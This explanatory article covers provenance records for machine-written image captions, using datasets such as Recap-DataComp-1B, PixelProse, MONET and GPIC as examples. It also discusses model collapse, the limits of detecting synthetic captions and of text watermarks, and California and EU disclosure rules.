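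The record should name the exact captioner, since two models from one company can produce quite different captions. If the model runs on a company's servers, the record should also include the date the captions were generated, because the company may change the model without changing its name.

The prompt can matter as much as the captioner, and a reader who doesn't know the prompts could easily mistake one model's captions for the work of two. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework*, one Qwen3.5 model described the same 4,494 web images twice, using a different prompt each time. The first prompt was the request for a detailed caption that Li and colleagues had used for Recap-DataComp-1B, and the second told the model to write as users write prompts, starting with the main subject. The first prompt produced captions averaging 328 words, and 60 per cent of them began with one of the 100 most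 common five-word openings. With the second prompt, the average was 187 words and the share was 14 per cent.

A model's apparent habit can also come from its prompt. In PixelProse, a dataset of 16 million captions, every caption checked in the same study began with a stock phrase. In *From Pixels to Prose*, Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024) describe generating the captions with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision. One of their prompts included an instruction to start with "This image displays:". Because they chose that phrase, it isn't evidence of Gemini's own style.

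Decoding settings help predict what happens in later rounds of training. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) retrained SmolLM2, a small language model, on its own text for nine rounds. Its perplexity on human text rose from 13.4 to 90.2 with greedy decoding, but only to 14.8 with sampling at temperature 1.

The record should also include later edits. One of MONET's "original" texts begins "(PERSON) designed this chess set in 1920", so somebody had removed the designer's name before MONET's developers received it. Any reported check should name the checker, because results can differ between checkers. For Recap-DataComp-1B, a Qwen model classified 17.7 per cent of the captions' claims as unsupported by the image, while a Gemma model classified 21.9 per cent as unsupported.

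The last item is the text used to train the captioner. Developers rarely record it with the captions, but no one can detect a caption loop without it.

A full record doesn't have to take much space. Most entries are the same for millions of captions, so a developer can store them once per captioning run and give each caption a run number. Four-byte run numbers for 100 million captions would take 0.4 gigabytes, while the GPIC dataset, which has about that many captions, takes up 12.9 terabytes.

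### One record worked through

The western kingbird photograph in Recap-DataComp-1B makes a good example, because Li and colleagues published most of what a record needs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original text | "Western Kingbird", from DataComp-1B |
| Captioner | LLaVA-1.5 design with LLaMA-3-8B and a CLIP image encoder |
| Inputs | The picture and a fixed prompt, without the original text |
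| Prompt | A request for a detailed caption, as descriptive as possible |
| Decoding | Greedy, at most 128 tokens |
| Date | 2024 |
| Later edits | None described |
| Checks | GPT-4V rated a sample of 10,000 captions from the dataset |
| Captioner's training text | 558,000 image-text pairs, 665,000 instruction examples, and pairs from HQ-Edit |

The last row makes it possible to count generations. Give human text a count of 0. A synthetic caption's count is then one more than the highest count among the captions that trained its captioner:

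g(caption) = 1 + max g(training captions).

BLIP almost certainly wrote the captions in the 558,000 pairs. If BLIP learned only from human text, its captions have a count of 1 and the kingbird caption has a count of 2. A captioner trained on Recap-DataComp-1B would write captions with a count of at least 3.

Taking the highest count exaggerates small influences, because a single synthetic caption in the training data is enough to raise it. An average is a useful second figure. If HQ-Edit is left out and people wrote all 665,000 instruction examples, BLIP's captions make up 46 per cent of the training text, and the average count for the kingbird caption is 1.46. If models with a count of 1 wrote the instruction examples, the average is 2. Li and colleagues don't say who wrote them, so the actual average can't be determined.

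If the record is missing an entry, the count is only a minimum. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what captions GPT-4V was trained on, so its captions have a count of at least 1. ShareGPT4V-7B was trained on those captions, so its own have a count of at least 2. Even a complete caption record omits the text used to train the captioner's language model, which may include synthetic text.

### A record makes a remedy possible

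Recording does not improve a caption. A developer could document every caption in a dataset perfectly and still train on all of them.

Li and colleagues kept the original text beside their new captions, which let them test a remedy by training CLIP models on different mixes of the two. With synthetic captions alone, accuracy on ImageNet was 36.0 per cent. Using the original text 10 per cent of the time raised it to 58.4 per cent, and using only the original text raised it to 69.7 per cent. The same 10 per cent mix raised the rate at which the model found the right caption for an MS-COCO picture from 53.0 to 60.9 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for original text alone. These gains came from training on the original text, which the team could not have done if they had overwritten it.

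### What three large datasets document

The papers that introduce PixelProse, MONET and GPIC describe the captioning in some detail. The table compares them with the list above.

| Item | PixelProse | MONET | GPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Released with the new captions | Released for 81.7% of images | Not among the listed fields |
| Captioner | Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | Four named models | Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct |
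| Prompt | Five, sometimes with the alt-text added | One for each model | One for each of four caption types |
| Date | Paper from 2024 | Work took "a few months" | Retrieval time for each image |
| Later edits to captions | Removal of personal information | None described | None described |
| Checks | Text in 100 images, by hand | People compared pairs of captions | 1,520 images, to choose a captioner |
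| Lowest possible generation count | 1 | 2 for ShareGPT4V-7B's captions | 2 |

The counts in the last row are based on what other papers report about the captioners. GPIC's count is at least 2 because Qwen2.5-VL rewrote some of the text used to train Qwen3-VL. None of the three papers gives decoding settings in its main description of the captioning or traces the captioners' own training data.

PixelProse keeps the original alt-text, but its prompts to Gemini varied at random, so a user also needs to know whether Gemini saw the alt-text for each caption. Otherwise, if a caption correctly names the Taj Mahal, the user cannot tell whether Gemini recognised the building or copied the name. The redaction was necessary partly because Gemini copied text from the pictures. Singla and colleagues found e-mail addresses in 1.23 per cent of the new captions, compared with 0.32 per cent of the originals.

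GPIC has the largest gap because it omits each image's web address. Chandrasegaran and colleagues left the addresses out to avoid publishing a huge index of links, though they kept each image's licence, attribution and retrieval time. About an eighth of the source images came from Wikimedia, where a file's page often describes exactly what the picture shows. To recover those descriptions, a user would have to search for each image through its attribution. The captions in GPIC's small test set have mixed origins because people wrote them by correcting a model's drafts.

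MONET is the best documented of the three, with a full datasheet and a source tag for each image. Even so, a caption called "original" may have been written by a model. About 11.0 million of MONET's images came from Common-Catalog, a collection of Flickr photographs that BLIP-2 had already captioned. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework* accompanies a release of about 490 million captions that has the same problem. In three of its nine source collections, BLIP-2 or Florence-2 wrote all or part of the text listed as the original supervision. Those three cover about 35 million images, or 7 per cent of the total. A developer who mixed in this text as a human anchor would be adding more synthetic captions.

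In *MONET*, 81.7 per cent of images have "original" captions, exactly the share that remains after subtracting Common-Catalog and another collection that had no captions. If those exclusions explain the figure, the "original" field leaves out the BLIP-2 captions but includes the prompts for MONET's 13.8 million generated pictures. In that case, 16 per cent of the "original" captions would be machine-written. The datasheet doesn't confirm this inference.

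Some of the prompts for those generated pictures began as synthetic captions of other images. Qwen3-4B expanded the prompts, an image generator produced the pictures, and captioners then described them. The source tags let a user remove all these pictures at once, which would be nearly impossible without a record.

### Audits and metadata formats

The Data Provenance Initiative, a collective of volunteer researchers, audits public training datasets. In 2024 it published an audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, which treated model-generated material as one kind of source and traced how datasets derive from one another. A generation count requires this kind of tracing, but the audit describes whole datasets rather than individual captions. A dataset-level entry can record that MONET contains synthetic text without identifying which captions BLIP-2 wrote.

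Croissant, a metadata format from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset's files and columns in a form that software can read. An extension for responsible AI adds fields on how people or machines annotated the data, so a developer can name a captioner in a Croissant file. If a dataset has several captioners, the dataset itself needs a column naming the captioner for each caption, and Croissant can only describe that column.

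The caption release of *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework* includes Croissant metadata with this extension. The paper also lists what an outsider needs to repeat its audit, including the source rows, the captioner and its instructions, and the formats for extracting and judging claims. The list omits the captioner's own training captions, which aren't needed to judge whether a caption is accurate but are needed to count how many generations of model-written captions preceded it.

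### Machine-written alt-text on the web

Even a dataset builder who keeps every original text can't be sure that people wrote it. Facebook began generating alt-text automatically in 2016, at first as lists such as "Image may contain: tree, sky, outdoor". Microsoft Office can suggest descriptions for pictures in documents, and many website tools now offer to fill in missing alt-text with a captioner. These descriptions help blind readers, who would otherwise often get no description at all.

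HTML has no standard place to record who wrote an image's alt-text, so a crawler saves a captioning model's sentence in the same form as a photographer's. The next dataset then lists both as original text. In a provenance record, the model's sentence would get a generation count of 0 when it should have at least 1.

The missing labels also make the extent of the problem hard to measure. Some tools add a standard phrase, such as Office's "Description automatically generated", and counting these phrases in a web archive would give a minimum number of machine-written descriptions. The count would miss descriptions from tools that don't add such a phrase, and those from which an author deleted it.

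The date a page was archived is better evidence of where its captions came from. Web text archived before 2016 is very unlikely to come from a modern captioner, so a developer who needs a reliable source of human-written captions could use old crawls. These would preserve the names of species and landmarks, but not of anything that became known later. For newer pages, an accurate record would list the author of the alt-text as unknown.

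### Detecting synthetic captions

If there is no record of where captions came from, a developer can train a classifier on examples of human and synthetic text and use it to label the remaining captions. A classifier can identify with almost perfect accuracy which of a few known captioners produced a long caption, but finding synthetic captions among web alt-text is much harder.

Detection is difficult partly because a detector's flags are less reliable when synthetic captions are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of captions are synthetic, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of human ones. Among 10,000 captions, it flags 475 of the 500 synthetic ones and 190 of the 9,500 human ones, so 71 per cent of its 665 flags are correct. That share would fall to 32 per cent if 1 per cent of the captions were synthetic, and rise to 98 per cent if half were.

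Whether 71 per cent is good enough depends on the use. One flag is weak evidence that a particular website publishes machine-written alt-text, but the detector works well as a filter. Discarding everything it flags would cut the synthetic share from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent and lose 2 per cent of the human text. That loss would be biased, probably towards the plain, complete descriptions that most resemble a captioning model's.

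Real detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. The best one that Drayson and colleagues trained was 94.8 per cent accurate on text like its training data and 86.1 per cent accurate on new subjects and a new model, GPT-4. At the lower accuracy, if it made errors at the same rate on human and synthetic text and 5 per cent of captions were synthetic, only about a quarter of the captions it flagged would be synthetic.

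Short captions make detection even harder, because each word carries only a little evidence. Nobody could reliably tell, for example, whether a person or BLIP wrote "two birds sitting on a tree branch". If a text started with a 5 per cent chance of being synthetic, and each token raised the odds by 5 per cent on average, the chance would be only 8 per cent after 10 tokens and 38 per cent after 50. It would exceed 99.9 per cent after 256 tokens, the length of the passages that Drayson and colleagues' models wrote. DataComp's original texts average about 10 words.

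Searching for stock phrases is simpler, but it works only for some captioners. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework* counted the captions that open with phrases such as "The image shows" in several model-written sets.

| Synthetic caption set | Captions with a stock opening |
|---|---|
| PixelProse | 100% |
| PD12M, as released | 99.98% |
| Danbooru, captioned by Florence | 77.3% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 0.36% |
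| CC12M, short captions by Qwen3-VL | 0% |

A filter for these phrases would remove all of PixelProse and almost none of Recap-DataComp-1B. The test was designed to measure style, but the result shows that using a single habit of phrasing to detect model-written captions can badly mislead.

### Watermarks

A text watermark puts the evidence in deliberately. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, one of them called green, and the captioner slightly favours green tokens. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In n tokens of ordinary text, about half should be green, with a standard deviation of √n/2. If G tokens are green, the test score is

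z = (G − n/2) / (√n/2).

A threshold of z = 4 would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. Since G can't exceed n, z can't exceed √n, so a caption needs at least 16 tokens to reach the threshold even if every token is green. If the watermark makes 70 per cent of tokens green, a typical caption needs about 100 tokens. Ten-word alt-text is too short for this test, however strong the watermark is.

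Pooling captions makes a watermark easier to detect. Twenty captions of ten tokens each from one website, with 70 per cent green tokens overall, would together score about 5.7. A watermark could therefore identify a site or dataset that relies on one captioner, but not a single short caption among human ones.

Watermarking also depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the captioner. Many captions in documented loops come from models with public weights, and anyone running such a model can leave the watermark off. Developers also often have a second model rewrite or merge captions, which weakens the watermark. With greedy decoding, a watermark can still affect the choice between two almost equally likely words, but there is very little room for it when the captioner copies the words on a sign.

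### A detector as protection against collapse

Drayson and colleagues tested whether an imperfect detector can protect a language model that trains on an unlabeled mix of human and synthetic text. They used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). In each round, the latest model continued Wikipedia passages, and a fresh copy of the original model then trained on a new pool of text. In the main test, the pool held equal amounts of human and synthetic text.

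Passages that the detector flagged remained in the pool. Each passage i was selected with probability proportional to (1 − q_i)^b, where q_i is the detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote it, and b is a constant that corrects for the detector's tendency to overestimate this probability. The final sample contained one and a half times as many passages as the pool, with no passage used more than ten times.

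Models trained on the whole pool got worse over nine rounds, while those trained on the weighted selection did not. With GPT-2 and unrestricted sampling, the final perplexity was 25.7 per cent lower with the detector than without it. In the other three versions of the main test, it was 1.5 to 4.5 per cent lower. The detector therefore clearly prevented collapse, but the benefit was usually small, partly because half the pool was human-written in every round.

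Models trained on the weighted selection even outperformed models trained on the human text alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that well-chosen synthetic text is useful, but the result may also reflect the amount of training. Their description implies that the selection was one and a half times the size of the whole pool. If so, the models trained on it saw three times as many passages as the models trained only on human text.

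The method would probably work less well on captions. It relied on passages far longer than most alt-text, and in the unprotected runs the synthetic text became easier to detect as it deteriorated, whereas a caption loop could lose names and variety while its sentences stayed ordinary. A detector also classifies text by origin rather than quality, so this method would favour the human-written furniture advertisement attached to a photograph of Indian food over an accurate synthetic caption.

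In this experiment, the detector estimated where captions came from, although that information could have been recorded. When developers generate captions themselves, recording the source takes less work and is more accurate than detecting it later. Detection is mainly useful for text from the open web, where no record exists.

### What the law requires

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, gave developers until 1 January 2026 to publish documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems offered to Californians. The documentation must give a high-level summary of the datasets, including their sources, approximate size, types of labels, any cleaning or modification, and dates of collection and first use. It must also state whether the developer used synthetic data generation, though explaining the purpose of the synthetic data is optional. A developer could meet this requirement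 with a single sentence covering billions of captions.

The European Union's AI Act requires somewhat more. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content, though they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template for the summary has a section where providers disclose whether they created synthetic data, or had it created, to train the model, what kinds of data it was, and which models generated it. This helps because a generation count requires the names of those models. But a provider that downloads a public dataset with synthetic captions might only have to name the dataset in a different section, because somebody else created the captions.

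Both laws deal with training data in bulk. Of the three duties, only the marking duty in Article 50 of the AI Act applies to individual outputs. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial, as far as technically feasible. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed more time for systems already on the market. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

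Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output as AI-generated, and this appears to cover captioning systems that write alt-text. It doesn't require crawlers to preserve the mark or dataset builders to record it. A mark stored as metadata beside the caption is lost when a crawler copies only the alt-text, and a watermark in the wording needs more words than most alt-text has.
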